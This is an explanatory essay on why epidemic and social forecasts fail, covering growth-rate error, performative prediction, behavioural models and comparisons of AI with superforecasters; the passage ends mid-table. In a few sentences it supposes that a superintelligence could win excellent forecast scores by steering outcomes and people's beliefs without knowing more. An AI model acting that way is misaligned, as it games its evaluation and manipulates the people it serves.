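
Much of the error in epidemic forecasts looks like chaos because it grows exponentially, but it has a different cause. In the early part of a wave, the number of cases after *t* days is roughly the current number multiplied by e^(rt), where *r* is the daily growth rate. If a forecaster's estimate of *r* is wrong by ε, the forecast will be wrong by a factor of

$$e^{\varepsilon t}$$

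An error of 0.05 a day in the growth rate is easy to make. If each infection leads to the next after about five days, this error is roughly the difference between a reproduction number of 1 and one of 1.28. The table shows the resulting error in the number of cases.

| Error in daily growth rate | After 7 days | After 14 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |
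| 0.025 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.0125 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

If an error in the estimated growth rate puts a forecast off by a factor of four after 28 days, halving that error reduces the factor to two. It also doubles the time the forecast stays within a factor of two, from 14 days to 28. In a chaotic system where errors double every day, halving the starting error would extend the forecast by only one day.

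If the count of current cases is 20% too low but the growth rate is right, the forecast will still be 20% too low after four weeks. In a chaotic system, the same error would grow. For an epidemic in steady growth, a forecaster therefore gains more from learning how fast infections are rising than from counting them perfectly.

Better data can quickly improve the estimate of growth. Suppose daily counts scatter randomly around a steady exponential trend by about 20%. A line fitted to the logarithms of one week's counts gives a growth rate with a typical error of 0.038 a day, which puts the projected count off by a factor of 2.9 after 28 days. With two weeks of counts, the typical error falls to 0.013 a day and the factor to 1.4. A forecaster who waits for the second week loses a week of warning, but could get part of the same improvement immediately from less noisy data, such as results from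 well-designed random testing.

The forecasting record fits this explanation better than chaos. American COVID-19 forecasts were usually too low while waves were building, which is what we would expect if many teams had underestimated the growth rate. Tiny errors in a chaotic system should push some forecasts too high and others too low. The evidence is only suggestive, because all the states went through the same few waves.

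In a real epidemic, a better estimate of the growth rate, like a perfect count of current infections, helps only until the growth rate changes. If the rate stayed fixed, reducing an error of 0.05 a day tenfold would keep the forecast within a factor of two for more than four months. But if the rate falls by 0.05 a day after two weeks because people start avoiding crowds, even a forecaster who knew the original rate exactly will predict twice the actual number of cases for day 28.

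## What happens when people react to the forecast?

An epidemic's growth rate can change because people react to a forecast of it. If officials announce that hospitals will be full in three weeks, people may stay at home, and the hospitals may then have beds to spare. Social scientists call such a forecast self-defeating. A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people react to it. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. Both are cases of reflexivity, in which people's responses to a prediction change the outcome.

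An epidemic forecast can change the epidemic's course by changing how people behave. Alessandro Vespignani, an epidemic modeller, told Northeastern University (2025) that it will rain even if everyone opens an umbrella, but an epidemic will spread differently if everyone takes precautions.

A forecast can change behaviour even if nobody publishes it. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a bad record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident and proves the agent wrong by driving more carefully.

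People's reactions to forecasts also make the forecasting record harder to interpret. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that an epidemic forecast can look wrong in hindsight largely because officials acted on it. A high forecast followed by a low count could be a bad forecast or a useful warning.

### When a public forecast can still come true

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a published forecast can be correct even if people always react to it. The forecaster has to find an announcement that will be correct after people have reacted to it.

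Imagine that people become more careful as the published forecast rises, so that next month's cases equal 1,000 minus half the forecast. If the forecaster announces 1,000, only 500 cases occur. If the forecaster announces 500, there are 750. The correct announcement *F* has to satisfy

$$F = 1000 - 0.5F$$

which gives *F* ≈ 667. Announcing 667 comes true, although there would have been 1,000 cases if people had expected none.

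The proof requires the outcome to be bounded and to vary continuously with the announcement, without jumps. If cases must lie between 0 and 1,000, the outcome can't be below an announcement of 0 or above an announcement of 1,000, so some announcement in that range must equal the outcome it produces. Mathematicians call such an announcement a fixed point, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities at once.

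The theorem shows that a correct announcement exists. To find it, the forecaster must know how people will respond, including how many will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If people in the example responded half as strongly, cases would equal 1,000 minus a quarter of the forecast. Announcing 667 would then lead to 833 cases, and the correct announcement would be 800.

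Trial and error may not find the answer either. In the next table, a forecaster first predicts 500 cases, then each time predicts the number that occurred last time. The mild response is the one above. In the strong response, cases equal 1,000 minus 1.5 times the forecast, but never fall below zero.

| Attempt | Mild: announced | Mild: cases | Strong: announced | Strong: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
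| 1 | 500 | 750 | 500 | 250 |
| 2 | 750 | 625 | 250 | 625 |
| 3 | 625 | 688 | 625 | 63 |
| 4 | 688 | 656 | 63 | 906 |
| 5 | 656 | 672 | 906 | 0 |

The mild case settles towards 667. The strong case swings more and more widely, even though a forecast of 400 would have come true. A better reasoner who knew that the response followed a straight line could have calculated it from the first two attempts and announced 400 on the third. Intelligence helps with this kind of reflexivity if people keep responding in the same way. In a real epidemic, though, immunity, the virus and public trust may all have changed by the third attempt.

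### When no announced number comes true

Governments often act when a forecast crosses a threshold, which breaks the condition of continuity. Suppose a forecast of 500 cases or more triggers a lockdown that leaves 200 cases, while a lower forecast triggers nothing and leaves 900. Every forecast of 500 or more is then too high and every lower forecast is too low, so no announced number comes true, however intelligent the forecaster is.

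Scriven objected to Simon's work on elections that some voters may abandon a candidate once a forecast shows them winning. Suppose 52% support the candidate, and 5% of all voters would switch away on hearing a forecast of victory. A forecast above 50% then leads to 47%, and one below 50% leads to 52%, so any published forecast of the candidate's share would be wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in markets. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

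An honest forecast becomes possible again if the government's response is uncertain. Suppose the chance of a lockdown rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 450 cases to 100% at a forecast of 550. At a forecast of about 506, the chance of a lockdown is 56%, and the average number of cases is also about 506. The forecaster can truthfully announce a 56% chance of 200 cases and a 44% chance of 900. These probabilities are right, but a hospital still doesn't know whether to prepare for 200 cases or 900 that month.

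The forecaster could also randomise. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that there is always a randomised forecast that is correct on average, even when the response jumps. With the original threshold, the forecaster could announce 499 in 43% of forecasts and 500 in the rest. The forecasts and the outcomes would then both average about 500. The paper also shows that an algorithm can learn such forecasts about as efficiently as ordinary ones, so computing power isn't the main obstacle.

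But every one of these announcements would be wrong by at least 300 cases. Anyone who tracked the two forecasts separately would soon notice that a forecast of 499 was followed by 900 cases and a forecast of 500 by 200. The forecasts would pass only those checks that treat nearly equal announcements as nearly the same.

A conditional forecast, such as "200 cases with a lockdown, 900 without", avoids the problem more simply. It can be true whatever the government decides, but it doesn't predict that decision.

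### Steering as well as predicting

Computer scientists call the general problem performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which distinguishes stable forecasts from optimal ones. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that followed from it. A forecast is optimal if it scores best when each possible forecast is judged on the outcomes it would cause.

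The two can be very different, as an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper shows. In it, the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the announced probability if that probability is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise. The table shows the expected Brier score, where lower is better.

| Announced probability | Actual chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
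| 30% | 31% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average and passes the usual checks, but gets the worst possible score. A forecaster who announces 0% scores far better, because the announcement makes the event almost impossible. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic had already shown in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that methods designed to find stable forecasts can settle on the forecast that scores worst.

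Reflexivity therefore weakens the idea of a best attainable score. When a forecast has no effect on the event, the forecaster can't get an expected Brier score below *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the event's true probability. When people react to the forecast, the forecaster can lower that minimum by pushing *p* towards 0 or 1. A superintelligence could get an excellent score this way without learning anything more about the world.

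Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced. Suppose parents are more willing to vaccinate their children if they expect other parents to do so. A forecast of at least 70% uptake leads to 95% uptake, and a lower forecast leads to 60%. A forecast of 95% would then come true, and so would a forecast of 60%. For measles, 95% uptake would usually prevent large outbreaks, but 60% would not. Both forecasts would get a perfect score, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that better protects children.

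A forecaster who chooses between these announcements influences the outcome as well as predicting it, so part of the success comes from control rather than foresight. That may be a good thing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, notes that people often make predictions to change the outcome, as when a doctor warns a patient about a disease, hoping to prevent it. But if the doctor succeeds, the prediction would be counted as an error in a record that measured only accuracy.

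A forecaster's power to steer people depends on whether they believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera models people who copy what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If they fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when nobody could have predicted their behaviour with a forecast kept private. The main obstacle is then earning that belief, and a superintelligence with a long record of success might be highly credible.

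### An agent set on defying the forecaster

The lockdown example depends on one government's threshold. Philosophers have a stronger example, called the paradox of predictability, in which an agent always does the opposite of what it hears predicted.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, set it out in a universe where the past fixes everything that happens. A predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to say which of the two numbers another agent will choose. The agent reads the slip and chooses the other number. For the prediction *P* to be correct, it would have to satisfy

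$$P = \text{not-}P$$

which has no solution. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited computing power and perfect information. The agent needs no free will either, since a very simple computer program could turn every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.

The paradox limits only what a predictor can announce. If the predictor always writes 0 when it can't find a correct answer, it can work out that the agent will choose 1. But if it wrote 1 on the slip, that would be wrong too. An observer outside the universe wouldn't have this problem, because its prediction has no effect inside it.

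Scriven argued that a prediction can fail even if it is kept secret. If the agent knows what information the predictor has, and can reason from it equally well, the agent can work out the prediction and defy it. Rummens and Cuypers accept that the predictor fails in this case, but reject Scriven's conclusion that the information must be false or imply nothing. They hold that the information still determines the choice, but the predictor's own calculation prevents a correct prediction.

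Scriven's argument has less force against a superintelligence, because a person could rarely reproduce its reasoning. Scriven accepted that a predictor can succeed as long as its skill stays mysterious. The argument applies better to two competing superintelligences. A person could still use a random device to avoid being predicted. If the device used quantum events, standard physics implies that no predictor could do better than state the odds.

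Few people in an epidemic try to prove the forecaster wrong, as the agent in the paradox does. They want to avoid illness, and if they falsify the forecast, it is a side effect. Many predictions also have a negligible effect on their subject. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of calculating Jupiter's orbit, which doesn't noticeably change the orbit. The paradox rules out a forecaster who can publicly predict everything, but it doesn't show how much of social life a forecaster could predict.

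### Predicting future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1957 that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict scientifically what they will come to know. In its simplest form, the argument is that anyone who could fully describe next year's discovery would already have made it. An epidemic forecaster faces this problem when the outcome depends on a vaccine that nobody has yet invented.

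Popper tried to prove the point about self-prediction in 1950, partly with Kurt Gödel's theorem that some mathematical questions can't be settled within a given system. Popper argued that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a question of this kind about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers object that a designer could build a computer that refuses such questions and prints an error message, and that this response would be easy to predict. They think Popper's other two arguments show only that a finite machine can't store a complete description of itself.

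A second, more important objection is that Popper's argument concerns what a forecaster will itself discover, so it doesn't rule out a more capable mind predicting what a less capable one will discover. A mathematics teacher can often predict which proof a student will find next week. A superintelligence might likewise predict human discoveries because it had already made them. It still couldn't state its own future discoveries in advance, and those might change the world more than human ones.

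Forecasters can also estimate the odds of a discovery without knowing its content. For example, they can use the number of vaccine candidates and past rates of success to estimate the chance that a vaccine will be ready within a year. That may be enough for planning hospital beds.

### How policy changes affected forecasts

Reactions clearly mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it is hard to measure how much forecast error they caused. In *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) checked projections they had made in the summer of 2020 for 72 cities, provinces and other places. The projections were meant to help choose sites for vaccine trials, which would need many infections between 15 September and 31 October.

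For each place, they simulated five possible paths for restrictions and took the lowest and highest results as their range. The reported number of cases fell inside the range in 27 places and outside it in 45. In 78% of those 45, the projections were too low.

| Assumption about policy | Places | Cases within range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51 | 25 (49%) |
| Incorrect | 21 | 2 (10%) |

Correct assumptions about policy were the only statistically significant predictor of success among the 17 factors examined, after adjusting for the others. The size of the effect is very uncertain. A correct assumption multiplied the odds of success by an estimated 15, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 209.

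Unexpected changes in case numbers may also have caused some of the policy changes. If cases rose unexpectedly for some other reason, the government would probably tighten restrictions, and the projection would then be wrong about both cases and policy. A perfect forecast of policy might therefore have fixed fewer errors than the table suggests. Even when the policy assumption was correct, about half of the projections failed.

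Some of the successful projections also had ranges so wide that they would have been hard to get wrong. The range for New York City was 741 to 416,358 infections. The projections for Paris put detected cases over 30 days at 0.41% to 0.52% of the population, but the actual figure was 3.7%.

Only three of 26 evaluated COVID-19 case models assumed that behaviour would change. Later models use more data on behaviour but may still hold it fixed. For example, the model in *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* used data on people's movements and indoor contacts but held both constant when forecasting.

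### Models in which people respond to the disease

A modeller can instead let behaviour change within the model. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, compared a standard epidemic model with three in which people become more careful as deaths rise. In one version, the transmission rate is

$$\beta(t) = \beta_0\, e^{-\zeta M(t)}$$

where β₀ is the rate before anyone reacts, *M* is the number of deaths a day and ζ measures how strongly people respond. At the strongest response the researchers allowed, 10 deaths a day would cut transmission by 39%, and 50 a day would cut it by 92%.

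They fitted the models to deaths in 19 US states and Washington, DC, from March to July 2020. Each behavioural model fitted better than the standard one in at least 18 of the 20 places. The standard model also underestimated how contagious the virus was and overestimated how many people would eventually catch it.

These errors have the same cause. In the standard model, a wave can end only when too few people remain susceptible. With a reproduction number of 2, that means about 80% of the population eventually catches the disease. But a wave can start to decline much earlier because people become careful. Fitting the standard model to such a wave accounts for the slowdown by underestimating how contagious the virus was from the start.

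This is good evidence that behaviour shaped the first wave, but it doesn't show that the behavioural models would have forecast it. Pant and colleagues fitted the models after the wave was over and chose places where deaths had clearly risen and fallen.

*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) tested three models' forecasts up to four weeks ahead in nine places, from Chicago to Jakarta. One model used Google's data on people's movements. The other two simulated people's response, one by moving some people into a more cautious group and the other by reducing transmission as reported deaths rose. No model was best everywhere, but the one with a cautious group often forecast at least as well as the one with movement data.

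In Bogotá and the South African province of Gauteng, people moved around less in early 2020 because of the global emergency, and this drop in the movement data meant the model's estimates wrongly showed that the epidemic had begun to shrink. The result supports the view that a better understanding of behaviour can sometimes replace data about it.

Models that fit past data about equally well can imply different explanations for it. In Santiago de Chile, the model with movement data estimated that each infected person would initially infect 4.2 others, while the other two models estimated 1.9 and 1.8. The models would probably produce very different forecasts of what would happen if people stopped being careful.

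Early data on a new epidemic also contain little information about how people will respond to it. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* tested this with simulations and found that the response was hard to estimate before the first wave, even with the right model and plenty of data on the disease, because people had not yet reacted. A superintelligence could look for clues in earlier epidemics, surveys and social media, but the new epidemic's own data would still lack this information.

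### Responding to the disease or to the forecast

All these models describe how people respond to the disease. If people stay at home because deaths have risen, a forecaster can learn that pattern and use it, just as they can with the effect of school holidays. This creates no paradox, because people would respond the same way without a forecast.

People's responses to the forecast itself are harder to learn, because they depend on who makes the forecast and who believes it. Past data include reactions to earlier forecasts, but those may be a poor guide to how people would react to a superintelligence. If it became famous for being right, far more people might act on its warnings than ever acted on a university team's, which would change the pattern it had learned.

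None of the studies above separates the two kinds of response. Gozzi and colleagues' models don't even distinguish voluntary caution from legal restrictions. Reactions to the hubs' weekly forecasts probably had little effect, since few people read the forecasts and many of the infections that would lead to hospital admissions over the next two weeks had already happened. The alarming projections of spring 2020 reached many more people and extended further ahead, so reactions to them had more opportunity to make them wrong.

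People's reactions to forecasts therefore seem unlikely to explain much of the hubs' error. Their reactions to the disease itself probably explain more, and better models could remove some of that error.

### Scenario projections

Epidemiologists often publish scenario projections based on stated assumptions so that they don't have to predict decisions. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began in December 2020 and published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospitalizations and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead under four scenarios. Most rounds combined two uncertain conditions, such as high or low vaccination and a new variant that spread more or less easily.

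*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) scored the hub's projections using only the scenarios closest to what happened, and excluded the period after an unexpected variant had become dominant. The first two rows of the table give the relative WIS of the hub's ensemble against two comparisons.

| | Cases | Hospitalizations | Deaths |
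|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Compared with four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |

The projections were much better than assuming nothing would change, which is a good result for such long horizons. They were worse than the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which usually drew on more recent data. The ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but they were far better than those of the individual models, whose 95% intervals typically contained only about 40% of outcomes.

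Turning points were hard to predict here too. The ensemble correctly predicted whether numbers would rise, fall or stay level 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It predicted only 24% of the increases.

The scenarios included realistic estimates of how easily Delta would spread, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that people's behaviour after a quiet early summer and fading protection from vaccines contributed to the error. The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better, perhaps partly because behaviour stayed relatively stable.

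Scenarios also go out of date. Unexpected variants became dominant an average of 22 weeks into the projections (median 16). The hub cancelled one round before publication because Omicron had already made its assumptions obsolete.

The scores cover only 31% of the weeks in all the scenarios, because most scenarios described conditions that never held. Choosing the closest scenario was also difficult. In 43% of comparisons, the selected scenarios and weeks did not score best, which suggests that some projections were right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the scenarios afterwards may favour the projections over ordinary forecasts, which get only one attempt.

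How people react may be the hardest part of a scenario to check. In three rounds, one of the two conditions was the level of restrictions and other precautions, and the researchers lacked the data to tell which scenario had come closest to what happened.

Suppose modellers project 900 cases without a lockdown and 200 with one. The first projection persuades the government to impose the lockdown, and 210 cases follow. The second projection was nearly right, but the first can no longer be checked, because nobody can observe whether there would have been 900 cases or 300 without the lockdown.

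Researchers can compare places that made different choices, but those places usually differ in other ways too. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models afterwards with the conditions that actually occurred, which would separate bad assumptions from bad modelling. The rerun wouldn't show how many people would have fallen ill under the policy the government rejected.

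## How predictable are other social outcomes?

Researchers at Columbia University effectively reran a small music market to see how differently it could turn out, which nobody can do with a real epidemic. Their experiment and later tests on social media posts, family life and world events show whether the limits on epidemic forecasts also apply to other social outcomes.

### Eight versions of the same music market

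*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people, most of them young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where visitors could also see how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

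The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. This difference was larger than the one between random halves of the independent group, so seeing other people's choices made success harder to predict. The effect was stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them randomly. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

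A simple model shows how early luck can have a lasting effect. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener downloads one of them with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. After many listeners, either song's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If 700 listeners instead chose at random without seeing the counts, the share would typically be within 2 percentage points of 50%. In the model, each lucky download makes a song's next one more likely, whereas luck in who infects whom mostly cancels out in a large epidemic.

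Prediction gets much easier once the market is under way. If the first song has 70% of the first 100 downloads, its final share will typically be within 5 points of 70%. Real visitors to Music Lab copied each other much less than the listeners in this model.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts conclude that such markets have "inherent limits on the predictability of outcomes", whatever the forecaster's skill or information. Their experiment supports the slightly narrower claim that the limit applies to forecasters who know the songs and the population but not which people will happen to choose first. Each world had only about 700 visitors and about 20 downloads per song, so a forecaster who knew every visitor's taste and order of arrival could have predicted more, though few real forecasters could know this.

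A trusted forecaster could also create hits by predicting them. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' popularity figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not become real for the market as a whole.

### How far will a post spread?

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times people would retweet a link on Twitter. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 and measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains:

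$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is the outcome, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average outcome. Predicting the average every time scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1.

Information about the link alone gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the person who posted it, such as their number of followers, raised R² to almost 0.2. Adding that person's past success raised it to 0.42 for all tweets and 0.48 for tweets with complete data. Adding other information after that barely raised R².

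The measures of content were crude, such as the website and a topic guessed from words in the title. A modern AI could read the article itself. But the researchers also knew how often people had retweeted the same link before. That history should partly reflect whatever made the link appealing, and it too improved the predictions only a little.

To estimate a ceiling on predictability, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million people, much as a disease would. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of a starting person and a reproduction number, R, here the average number of people who repost after seeing one person's post. The variation among those 1,000 runs is the uncertainty left for a forecaster who knows the network, the starting person and R exactly.

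| Test | R² |
|---|---|
| Simulation, all posts equally contagious | 0.93 |
| Simulation, R varies by 15% between posts | 0.60 |
| Best model on real tweets | 0.48 |

The highest possible R² falls when some posts are more contagious than others, probably because a few highly contagious posts cause very large cascades whose size depends heavily on luck. It also falls quickly as the forecaster's estimate of R gets less accurate. With an R of 0.3, increasing the error in that estimate from 20% to 30% lowered the highest possible R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

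The best model had explained 80% of what any model could if the real ceiling was 0.60, but only about half if it was 0.93. Martin and colleagues think the realistic ceiling is close to what they achieved, but nobody has measured how much real posts differ in R. Their simulation also leaves out features of real networks, such as groups of friends who all follow one another.

Most posts also resemble the small outbreaks that are hardest to predict in epidemiology. Fewer than 3% of the links in the study received 10 or more retweets, and the simulations matched the average spread only when the reproduction number, R, was between 0.2 and 0.3.

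### Why are individual lives hard to predict?

The Fragile Families Challenge asked researchers to predict how American families were doing when a child was 15, mostly from data collected between the child's birth and age 9. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The data covered 4,242 families and 12,942 variables, drawn partly from interviews with parents, teachers and children. Teams saw the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for other families.

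The 160 teams predicted six outcomes. The best R² was about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship, and about 0.05 for the child's perseverance ("grit"), eviction, a parent or other caregiver losing a job, and a caregiver joining job training. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if a team had predicted the average for everyone.

The best entries were only somewhat better than a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Many did worse than this regression. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining the predictions helped little.

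A forecast of a rare event can be useful even if its R² is low. Suppose half of all families have a 2% chance of eviction and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who knows each family's chance exactly gets an R² of only 0.03, though one group's risk is five times the other's. A city could use this forecast to decide where to offer assistance, even though it can't identify which families will lose their homes.

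To find out what the algorithms had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, were far from the best algorithm's predictions. The names below are pseudonyms.

- Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly after the last measurement at age 9. Her mother became depressed and Bella struggled at school.
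- Charles briefly attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades for that term averaged 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15, then recovered when his mother made him move back upstairs.
- Lola did better than predicted, at 3.75 against 3.04. Neighbours and relatives had given her a lot of support that the survey did not record.
- Hennessey averaged 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. She had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest available answer but did not convey their violent relationship.

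These explanations are plausible, but the families knew how things had turned out, and people can usually find a reason for a surprising result. Forty interviews also can't show how much of the total error came from each cause.

Lundberg and colleagues split the squared error into irreducible error, which here is the variation among children with identical records, and learning error, which comes from misjudging the average for those children.

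Learning error is probably large here, because the teams had outcomes for only 2,121 children. Even a model with 1,000 variables and their pairwise combinations has 500,500 quantities to estimate. Adding variables can therefore make predictions worse unless the number of children also grows. An expert could narrow down the variables and combinations, but Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that anyone knows enough to do so. A superintelligence might gain that knowledge from other studies and so learn more from the same 2,121 children.

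### A ceiling for one dataset and a ceiling for the world

A dataset's ceiling is the best accuracy attainable with that dataset, while the world's ceiling is the best attainable with everything anyone could have measured before making the prediction. A better question about Hennessey's mother would have raised the dataset's ceiling without changing the world's. If nothing at age 9 could have revealed that Bella's father would die, his death limits both ceilings.

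*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that nobody can tell how close forecasts are to the limit of what can be predicted, because nobody knows what people will be able to measure or what future algorithms will achieve. The paper therefore objects to calling an outcome unpredictable when researchers have only failed to predict it from one survey. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to treat the Fragile Families result as a limit on superintelligence. But it gives no reason to expect that the information needed for better predictions exists, and the paper accepts that some outcomes may be truly random.

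### What richer records add

The best-known counterexample to the Fragile Families result is life2vec, a model from *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023). It was built from Danish government records on about 6 million people from 2008 to 2015, and it treats each person's diagnoses, jobs, income and moves as a sequence, much as a language model treats words.

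Researchers used a model called life2vec to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years. It scored 0.41, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and this was 11% better than the other methods they tried. They argue that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with detailed enough data.

The contrast with Fragile Families is partly because the two studies predicted different outcomes. Many deaths follow an illness that is already in the health records, just as most COVID-19 deaths followed a positive test. Life2vec did better for people with more health events, which fits this explanation. The studies also used different scores, so life2vec's 0.41 does not mean that death was twice as predictable as school grades.

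Language models may reduce the data needed. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained one on written life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey, then used it to predict the next event in a person's life. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional model. Most of this gain came from better timing, since it predicted the event alone correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2%. Some events were also easy to predict, such as the end of military service after its start. Still, the result suggests that knowledge from outside a survey can improve predictions, as one would expect if learning error is large.

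*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used a detailed survey and others used government registers covering the whole population. The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted parents who had a child with the share of actual parents whom the model identified. A perfect score is 1.

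| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in training data | 987 | About 4 million |
| Simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The comparison favors the survey model because a larger share of the survey's respondents had a child, which makes a high F1 easier to achieve. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, within the margin of error of the register model's 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model had less error.

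The survey's main advantage was that it recorded whether people intended to have a child. A model using only those intentions scored 0.64, and 62% of the survey entries failed to beat it. The best register model barely improved when trained on more than 100,000 people. A version of life2vec and a language model fine-tuned on life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below a standard machine-learning method.

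Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. They got the lower figures by assuming that all unplanned births, 17% of the total, come from random contraceptive failure, and the higher ones by assuming that 1% of births do. The estimate is unusually good because it uses independent knowledge of biology and doesn't depend on how well the contestants did. It shows that chance in reproduction explains only part of the contestants' error.

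The rest may be unavoidable, though. In the simulation, people never change their minds about having a child, and couples who want one start trying immediately and don't separate. Real people are less consistent, which would lower the ceiling. Better medical knowledge might raise it, since some differences in fertility that the simulation treats as random may have measurable causes. Neither dataset included medical treatment records or genetic data.

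### Can AI forecast world events as well as the best people?

Forecasts of elections, wars and economic figures allow a more direct comparison between human and artificial intelligence, because people and AI systems can answer the same questions using public information. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

ForecastBench is a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a computer generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close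 the gap in late 2026.

By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system scored best among them, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and in preliminary results 17 entries did so on the computer-generated questions. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that the superforecasters still had the best overall score that month.

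"Indistinguishable" means the test could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing the two are equally accurate. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute estimates how they would compare today by adjusting for question difficulty. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same objection more forcefully. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in its superforecasters' reputation, but the objection is sound.

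Metaculus has compared AI systems with its top human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, on the same new questions. The table shows the results for a team of the best AI systems, from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Scores below zero mean the Pros did better.

| Quarter | AI team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
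| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

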